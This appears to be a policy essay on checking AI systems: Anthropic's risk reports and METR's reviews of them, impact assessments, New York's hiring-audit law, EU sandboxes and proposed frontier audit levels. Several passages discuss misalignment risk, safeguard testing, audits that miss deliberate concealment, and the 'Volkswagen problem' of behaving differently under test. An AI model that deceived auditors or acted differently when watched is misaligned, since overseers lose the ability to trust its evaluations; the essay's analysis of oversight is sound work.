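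A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious conversations. Anthropic later used one of its models to search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from attempts to test the safeguards.

Anthropic had published its previous risk report in February, while the filters were still off. An outside reader would have had little chance of discovering the gap, because there was no log to check the report against. Documentation depends on what the writer knows, and Anthropic's own monitoring had failed. Anthropic did publish the embarrassing facts once it had them, and it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

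METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined another part of the August report, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than anyone can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

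They could say this because they had seen more than the public had. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below 2, and it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may have been accurate, but it concealed how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic was of it, which nobody outside the company could have known without the private version.

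### What redaction hides

Alongside the review, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether they affected the findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

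Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a trend in benchmark scores, which Brinsa reports at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are, the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit about equally well. Readers who have only the benchmarks therefore can't tell a slight speed-up from a near tripling, and have to trust METR for a more precise estimate.

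Anthropic had a serious reason for redacting details of how to speed up AI research, since they would help competitors and could make the danger worse. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The problem is that the company being assessed decided which evidence was too sensitive, and it had a commercial interest in that decision.

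Redaction doesn't always do this much damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes very little effort, and any law that allows redactions should require one. SB 53 goes part of the way by requiring developers that remove trade secrets or security details to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and to keep the full version for five years.

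The terms of access also matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. Reviewers who have only the text can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence presented, but they can't check the evidence itself. For the November work, METR also had internal data and interviews with staff, but it didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so that work was still a review of records rather than a test.

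These reviews have had some effect. In its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its case that the risk from automated research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text in response. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, after the November review, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

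METR, a competent reader with private access, found a misleading emphasis within three months, but it had this access because Anthropic agreed to it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company to see the full evidence. In Europe, the code of practice already entitles the AI Office to unredacted model reports from its signatories, except for what national security law protects. If it has enough staff, the office could therefore read what METR wasn't allowed to publish.

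### How an impact assessment works

Documentation of a model reveals little about what will happen where it is used, such as in a particular welfare office. *Expert opinion* (Edwards, 2022), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, criticised the draft AI Act for treating AI providers like manufacturers of dishwashers. How a customer adapts and uses a system may matter as much as how the provider built it, and only the customer can arrange for staff to oversee it properly. But the customer often can't see the training data or change the model. A good impact assessment therefore needs both the provider's documentation and the customer's knowledge of its own work.

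Suppose a Canadian government department wants software that reads applications for a disability benefit, approves the simple ones and passes the others to staff. Methods differ in their details, but the assessment would go roughly like this:

1. **Describe the use.** The team records which decision the software makes, which ones staff make and how the office works today. "The software assists officers" is too vague, because it could mean sorting the post or deciding who gets paid.
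2. **Identify the people affected.** These are mainly the applicants, but also their families and the staff. The team looks for groups that may fare worse, such as people whose doctors write by hand.
3. **Rate likelihood and severity.** If 20,000 simple applications arrive each year and the software wrongly diverts 3% of them, 600 people will wait longer. A few extra weeks may be a nuisance for one applicant and cost another their home.
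4. **Choose measures.** Staff could check a weekly sample, or applicants could ask for a person to look at their case. The team should also consider not using the software.
5. **Obtain sign-off.** A named official accepts the remaining risk. This should be someone who can stop the project and whose career doesn't depend on launching it.
6. **Publish.** Applicants and outside experts can then point out what the team missed.
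7. **Revise.** The team repeats the assessment on a fixed date, and earlier if the software, the rules or the applicants change.

The department has to do this before it signs a contract for the software. Afterwards, cancelling is expensive, and the team will be looking for reasons to go ahead.

### The Canadian scoring system

Since 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that gives points for risk and for mitigation. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the data, the type of decision and its effects on people. For example, departments must state whether the applicants are particularly vulnerable and whether the effects of the decision are reversible. The mitigation questions cover, among other things, whom the department has consulted and how it will test the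 data for bias.

The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

| Level | Score | Typical effects on people | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The software may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The software may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person | The department's deputy head |
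| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

From Level II upwards, the department must also have an expert review the system and publish at least a summary of the review.

Suppose the answers for the disability benefit receive these invented scores. The real questionnaire has different totals, but the percentages work the same way.

| Risk area | Points | Maximum |
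|---|---|---|
| Project | 14 | 30 |
| System | 20 | 40 |
| Type of decision | 6 | 10 |
| Effects on people | 42 | 60 |
| Data | 28 | 60 |
| Total | 110 | 200 |

The raw score is 110 ÷ 200 = 55%, which is Level III. But if a department gets at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Suppose this one gets 34 out of 40, or 85%:

110 × 0.85 = 93.5, and 93.5 ÷ 200 = 46.75%

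The system drops to Level II, so it may now make final decisions by itself and no longer needs the deputy head's approval. The same happens to any system with a raw score between 51% and nearly 59%, provided the department gives enough of the right answers about its precautions.

It makes sense to reward precautions, but the team that wants the system answers the questions about consultation and testing. Its reward is permission to remove the human decision-maker, who may be the most important precaution. It would be safer to let mitigation reduce the paperwork and use the raw score to determine whether a person must make the decision.

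The scoring still has an advantage over a free-form essay because it attaches consequences to answers. Canada's immigration department rated its software for sorting visitor visa applications at Level II. The software can find routine applicants eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. This was a sensible way to limit the harm, because applicants are much less likely to suffer from a mistaken approval than from a mistaken refusal.

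### Who has to do one, and who checks

Canada's directive binds federal departments. A bill that would have put duties on private companies died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how, how often and for how long they will use it, who may be affected, the specific risks, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

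The European Parliament wanted to require the assessment for high-risk systems generally, according to Smuha. In the final version, an ordinary private employer that uses software to reject applicants doesn't have to do one. This leaves out many of the people the high-risk class is supposed to protect.

In November 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It starts with an analysis of the context, which also determines how much further work the system needs. The team then consults the people affected, rates the risks and writes a plan to reduce them. To rate a risk, the team considers how serious the harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could reverse it and how probable it is. Consultation is a separate stage in HUDERIA,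 whereas Article 27 doesn't require the organisation to speak to anyone affected.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from May 2025, gives organisations guidance on when to assess a system, what to record and how to fit assessments into their other procedures.

| Method | Who must use it | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | An expert from Level II, and senior approval from Level III |
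| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers, from December 2027 | A market surveillance authority receives the result but doesn't have to approve it |
| HUDERIA | Nobody, unless a government requires it | Whoever that government appoints |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it | Nobody by default, as it is guidance without a certificate |

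Under Article 27, the organisation sends its results to the authority on a standard template. When the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in 2025, it was planning guidelines that would include this template. A template makes it easier to compare thousands of assessments, but also easier for organisations to complete them without thinking. The act's list of fines for deployers doesn't mention Article 27, so any penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law.

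HUDERIA is probably the best of these methods for a system that could seriously affect people's rights, because it makes the team consult the people affected. Canada's method is the most useful model for a law, since a high score has automatic consequences. A legislator could combine the two fairly easily by requiring consultation above a certain score.

### What happened when governments tried it

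New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied disclosure rule for AI. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish 0.7 and keep using the tool.

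A team led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only if a hiring tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit may therefore be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may not use such a tool. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which it is.

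The city's enforcement didn't clear this up. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place.

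In Canada, Joanna Redden and colleagues compiled a register of about 300 automated tools that public bodies had used or tested. When they released it in 2024, drawing outside attention to the gap, the federal government had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. Many of the tools fell outside the directive that requires assessments, because they didn't make administrative decisions, predated it or belonged to other levels of government, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a rate of non-compliance. But a federal scheme that had been mandatory for four years should probably have produced more than 20 assessments.

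The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what the developers of large models disclose. It gives each company one point for each of 100 items it discloses, such as the sources of its training data. The average score was 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. The researchers had changed the items and made some harder, so not all of the fall reflects greater secrecy. The index also can't show whether regulators are now better informed, because it counts only public information and most documentation under the EU's code goes to officials.

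The earlier increase is more encouraging. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked the companies to submit reports, and on average the companies disclosed new information on nearly 17 of the 100 items, though no law required them to. They evidently already had the information and released it when the researchers asked specific questions and planned to publish the scores.

### How the paperwork fails

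Copied text is the easiest failure to spot. If ten hospitals submit the same paragraph about risks to patients, the vendor probably wrote it. In similar cases, Article 27 of the EU AI Act lets an organisation rely on an earlier assessment or on the provider's. Doing so is reasonable for facts about the model but not for facts about the hospital. An official could look for details that only the hospital would know, such as who covers for the responsible doctor at night.

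If the department signed its contract in March and finished the assessment in September, the assessment came too late to influence the choice of system. Another sign of a late assessment is that every measure it lists is something the department or the vendor was already doing.

It is harder to tell from outside whether anyone reads the assessments, since a filed assessment looks the same either way. It helps to ask the authority how many questions it sent back last year. If it received 500 assessments and asked about none of them, it probably didn't read them. New York's enforcement had the same weakness, as the department missed most of what the comptroller's auditors found at the same companies.

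If a document's findings carry no consequences, officials may notice a problem and be unable to act on it. Smuha makes a broader complaint of this kind about the AI Act, arguing that it leaves many of the important tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress. Edwards warned that providers assessing their own risks might game the process or, more charitably, be too optimistic. Optimism is probably the more common problem, since a team that has worked on a product for two years can honestly underestimate its faults.

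### Does unchecked writing change anything?

Defenders of documentation and impact assessments argue that writing them is useful even if nobody reads them. An engineer who has to name the groups a system may harm will think about them, and may fix a problem as a result. A manager who has to sign the document will ask questions first.

There is some evidence that documentation helps the next team to use a dataset. In a 2021 study, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a task with a flawed dataset. Those who also received a datasheet, a structured description of where the data came from and how people collected it, raised ethical problems earlier and more often. Helping the next team is a good reason to require documentation, but the sample was small, and because the engineers were reading someone else's datasheet, the study doesn't show that writing one improves the writer's own work.

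Privacy assessments have a longer track record. In 2008, the legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared two American departments that had the same legal duty to assess privacy risks before introducing travel documents with radio chips. The Department of Homeland Security examined the risks in some detail, but the State Department wrote only a very brief assessment of its new passports. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed much of the difference to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expert staff and influence within the department. Requiring an assessment therefore seems to change decisions mainly where someone with influence already cares about the result.

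*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why good paperwork and weak protection can coexist. In the model, a vendor must make its system auditable up to a set minimum, for instance by documenting it, and then decides how much effort to put into preventing harm. The customer decides how closely to monitor the system, and monitors less if switching to another vendor would be expensive, because it could do little about any problems it found.

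In their worked example, harm has a 60% chance if the vendor makes no effort, and each unit of effort reduces that chance by the same amount. The vendor's effort is

effort = penalty × (exposure from documents and monitoring + exposure from outside audits)

up to the 0.6 that eliminates the harm. "Exposure" roughly means how likely it is that evidence of a problem reaches someone who can impose the penalty. Burnat and Davidson calculated the last three rows below, and the first follows from their equations if the documentation minimum is set to zero:

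| Setting | Vendor's effort | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation minimum, expensive to switch | 0.09 | 51% |
| Documentation minimum, expensive to switch | 0.23 | 37% |
| Documentation minimum, cheaper to switch | 0.33 | 27% |
| The same, with strong outside audits | 0.60 | 0% |

The numbers are illustrative, since Burnat and Davidson set most of the quantities to 1 for convenience and didn't fit the model to real companies. A real audit wouldn't reduce the chance of harm to zero. But the model still helps explain why documentation reduces harm even without an auditor, which is that it makes evidence more likely to surface. If the penalty is zero, the vendor's effort is zero in every row, and the chance of harm stays at 60% regardless of how much documentation the vendor produces.

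The model leaves out the benefit defenders have in mind, that a conscientious engineer may notice a fault while writing the document. This surely happens, but it helps most at companies that were already trying to be careful, and a legal duty exists largely for those that weren't. New York's experience suggests that many employers won't even produce the document without credible enforcement.

Legislators could require each assessment to end with a dated list of the changes the organisation made because of it, to show how much writing the assessments achieves. The disability office might record that it added a weekly sample in May, before the software went live. An official could verify that in an afternoon, without a harmonised standard or any knowledge of machine learning. If most organisations leave the list blank for systems that decide who gets a job or a benefit, the defence is wrong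 for those systems, and the authority will know where to send its first inspectors.

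## Moving from interim measures to independent checks

Even a careful impact assessment is an organisation's own account of its system. Governments can bring in outsiders gradually, starting with supervised tests for a few companies and voluntary audits, then requiring outside checks for some uses. But they risk stopping halfway, because a government that can point to a test programme and a certificate may feel less need for an assessor who can refuse to approve a product.

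### Supervised tests in regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, an authority supervises a company while it develops and tests a new product. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one in 2016, and sandboxes have since spread to more than 70 jurisdictions, according to *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026).

The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one national AI sandbox, which it may share with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027. The AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes.

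A company first agrees on a plan with the authority, then trains and tests its system under supervision, sometimes with real users. Officials advise it on risks and on how to meet the act's requirements, and they can suspend the tests if they find a serious risk that nobody can reduce. At the end, the company gets an exit report describing what it did and what the tests showed. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the report "positively into account" and speed up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent, but the report gives no presumption of conformity.

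Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, expects problems with capacity, coordination and attractiveness. A sandbox team has to understand machine learning, product safety and fundamental rights, and must also work with the data protection and equality bodies whose laws still apply during the tests. In June 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running. Five countries were actively preparing one, four had declared firm intentions and 16 had published no detailed plans. (The count leaves out Greece.)

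Spain had admitted 12 of 44 applicants, including makers of a credit-risk tool, a facial recognition system and software that compares job applications with a job's requirements. If all 27 EU countries admitted 12 systems each, one round would cover 324. The EU has up to about 7,400 potential providers, so most would never get a place.

The new deadline also leaves little time for testing. Spain took just over three months to go from its first call for applications to the start of testing. At that pace, a country that issued its first call on 2 August 2027 would start testing in November, a few weeks before the rules for listed uses apply.

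Coordination is difficult because each country runs its own programme. Ahern warns that companies may look for the most lenient sandbox, and that officials may interpret the act differently from the standards that appear later. A company that had followed its supervisor's advice might then have to redesign its product. The Commission has to adopt common rules for sandboxes, and Ahern wants it to do so decisively. Countries could also pool their experts in a joint sandbox, but Ahern found no sign that any planned to.

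Finally, companies may not want to take part. They would have to show officials their trade secrets, and possibly their faults, and would not get a certificate in return. The act also offers little relief from other laws during the tests. A large company with good lawyers may prefer to apply the standards directly once they exist, or pay for a private test facility.

Some legal scholars propose making sandboxes more attractive by giving successful participants a presumption of conformity. This would save duplicate work, but officials who had spent months helping a company improve its product would then be judging the result. To avoid the same conflict of interest, the act bars notified bodies from designing or advising on the systems they assess. It would be better to treat the exit report as evidence and have someone else decide whether the system conforms.

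That evidence will save time only if an assessor can reuse it. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues distinguish the regulatory sandbox, which provides supervision and legal guidance, from a "technical sandbox", where a team measures properties such as accuracy, robustness and bias. They suggest that the same kind of technical sandbox could serve a provider's self-assessment, a regulatory sandbox and a notified body's examination. An assessor could then rerun the original tests on a new version of the product. The proposal is theoretical, but it suggests a sensible condition for admission: every participant should leave its test data, settings and results in a form that another team can use to rerun the tests.

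### Voluntary audits of frontier developers

Sandboxes suit companies preparing a particular product for the European market. The largest AI developers have many models, including some they use only internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes auditing the whole company. An auditor would get access to non-public information, verify the company's claims about safety and security, and compare what the company does with its own policies, the law and industry practice.

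An accurate audit of one model can still mislead. The auditor may examine the public chatbot while an internal version with fewer safeguards has access to far more of the company's systems. The company may also loosen a filter the week after the audit, or protect its public service well but leave the model itself easy to steal.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence an audit deserves:

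| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What it could still miss | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, logs, safety files and staff | Problems outside the samples, deliberate concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
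| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models and the right to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-4 is meant for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side has to assume that the other may cheat.

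The recommended minimum, AAL-1, would change little at the leading companies. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), it resembles the outside testing they already use. Under AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. AAL-2 would be a real improvement because auditors would repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

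METR's access to data and staff in its November study of Anthropic resembled that of an AAL-2 audit, but the study didn't include the model tests that even AAL-1 would normally involve. It therefore doesn't fully match either level, but the levels are still useful for identifying what was missing.

Neither of the lower levels can reliably catch a company that tries to deceive its auditor. In a conversation published by Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test.

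A company can also decline a voluntary audit, limit its scope or choose a friendlier auditor next time. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, which could revoke an audit firm's accreditation. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. Some of the proposal's more than 40 contributors come from organisations that could do audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in demand for them. But the independence they call for would restrict those organisations.

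Before they pass a law, governments can make audits a condition of public contracts, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. This is probably the quickest way to create steady work for auditors, though it wouldn't affect companies that don't sell to the government.

### Private verifiers with a state licence

Some American state proposals would go further and license private auditors as "independent verification organisations". California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, is an early example. In its first version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some claims for injury or damage. The bill did not become law that year.

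Under this scheme, specialists could update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and developers would have a reason to volunteer. But several verifiers competing for the same few clients would be tempted to make their certificates easy to get, much as Gujarat's auditors reported convenient readings. The legal defence makes this worse, because a worthless certificate could defeat a victim's claim, whereas an ordinary certificate would leave the victim free to sue.

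A state that wants to try the model should therefore start without the legal defence. It could license the verifiers, repeat some of their tests and publish how often each verifier refuses a certificate. If their work proved reliable after a few years, legislators would have evidence to help them decide whether a certificate should affect liability.

### What a management certificate covers

Companies can already get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, or how it sets policies, assigns responsibilities, handles risks and improves its procedures. It contains no technical specification for individual AI systems, and Autischer and colleagues warn that a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act.

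Their own emotion recognition software shows the difference between auditing a company's procedures and testing its model. A company selling the first model could have had a risk policy, a trained manager and regular internal reviews. An auditor could have certified all three without running the model, and so without noticing how uncertain its answers were.

An ISO 42001 certificate still has some value, because a company that assigns responsibilities and keeps records will be easier to assess later. A customer choosing between two suppliers may reasonably prefer the certified one. But even on a product page, the certificate describes the company, so a hospital or employer should also ask for test results on the product it is buying.

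An organisation can get a management certificate without anybody measuring what its products do. The company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose also cover management, but even the lowest level of audit includes tests of a model.

### Compulsory checks for a few uses first

The AI Act is often less strict than its reputation suggests. For example, it prescribes internal control for systems that underwrite loans or decide on social benefits, although Fortune reported that both must undergo an "external" conformity assessment.

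Article 43(6) of the act lets the Commission change this without a new law, by adopting a delegated act that moves listed uses such as these to assessment by a notified body. The Commission has to consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. But it has no deadline and no duty to reach a decision, so it may never use the power.

Recruitment tools would be a good place to start independent checks, because complaints won't reveal much there and assessors could use the same tests for many products. Credit scoring would be a reasonable second choice because lenders eventually learn which borrowers repaid. General assistants that employers also use for recruitment should come later, since assessors would first have to decide what they are assessing.

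Requiring checks for one use of AI first also helps to build the profession. An assessment firm won't train 50 people for work that may never become compulsory, but it might if the law guaranteed several hundred recruitment systems to assess from a known date. The same teams would need much less time for their fiftieth system than for their first. Phasing doesn't remove the shortage of assessors, though, because they have to reassess systems that change. Governments must therefore keep adding staff as the requirement extends to each new use.

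Products already on the market also need a compliance deadline. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were on the market before the rules began. The exemption for older systems sold only to private companies has no end date.

### What should start the next phase

Legislators can start a new phase on a fixed date, when standards and assessors are ready, or when a model reaches a certain capability.

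With a fixed date, companies can plan and assessment firms know when to expect customers. But the date may arrive before the preparations are finished. Europe's rules for medical devices and its AI Act both had fixed dates, and legislators postponed both.

The readiness trigger in the Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus depended on support measures, "which may include harmonised standards, common specifications, and Commission guidelines". The proposal's final dates were the same as those now in the law, so the trigger could only have made the rules apply earlier. The rules for listed uses had a six-month notice period, so the Commission would have had to act before 2 June 2027 to bring them forward. With a single standard cited by December 2026, an early start would have been unlikely unless the Commission had decided that its own guidelines were enough.

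The trigger also covered only part of readiness, because the support measures it listed were all documents. The Commission could have started the countdown once every standard was finished, even if there were hardly any notified bodies to apply them.

The final law doesn't say outright why legislators dropped the trigger, but the parliamentary committee was right to worry about legal certainty, because a company could have had only six months' notice of when the rules would begin. The recital on the new dates also mentions legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays. It says the Commission should have the supporting measures in place "in due time", but sets no penalty or fallback if they are late.

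A readiness trigger without final dates would be worse, because anyone who benefits from delay would have a reason to keep the standards unfinished, and companies help write them. Legislators could instead require the Commission to adopt common specifications if a standard is still missing a year before the fixed date. Late preparation would then create work for the institutions responsible for it, without making people affected by the systems wait longer for protection.

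Capability thresholds make sense for frontier models, but a fixed one such as the EU's will become outdated. As an illustration, Brundage and colleagues offer a relative definition that would cover companies that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. This definition adjusts as the technology improves, but somebody has to decide which system is best, and a company can drop out of the group while its models remain just as dangerous. A relative threshold should therefore add new companies without automatically dropping old ones.

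Fixed dates are the best choice for recruitment, credit and most other high-risk uses, as long as the law also specifies what happens when preparations fall behind. For frontier models, the duty should start when the model reaches the threshold, because the company may release it before a fixed date arrives.

### A checklist for interim measures

Five questions help to tell whether an interim measure is leading to verification or replacing it:

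- **Does it have a dated next step?** The law should name the day on which an outside check begins. "When the market is ready" is not a date.
- **Has anyone funded the assessors?** Training has to start before providers pay any fees, and firms that prepare early, as DEKRA did, need the deadline to hold.
- **Can assessors reuse the records?** They need the test data, the settings and the version of the system, in a form that lets them repeat the test. A summary won't do.
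- **Can someone inspect?** An official should be able to see the system and the company's records without its consent. The AI Office can now do this for the systems it supervises, and it can also make a provider's commitments binding.
- **Which body has to act, and what happens if it doesn't?** A power that nobody has to use, such as the one in Article 43(6), is not enough.

Spain's sandbox does fairly well on records and inspection because officials are present during the tests. Its participants also know when the high-risk rules will apply, but for most of them the next step is still internal control. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not lead to a further check, and no public body has to act on it. Voluntary audits of frontier developers can produce excellent records, but the developer decides whether to have another one.

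The Commission could fix the largest gap in the EU's plan without waiting for Parliament. It could announce now that it will decide by the end of 2028, after a year of internal control, whether a notified body must assess recruitment software, and that it will publish its reasons either way. Assessment firms would have two years to prepare, and authorities would know which provider files to collect and check first.
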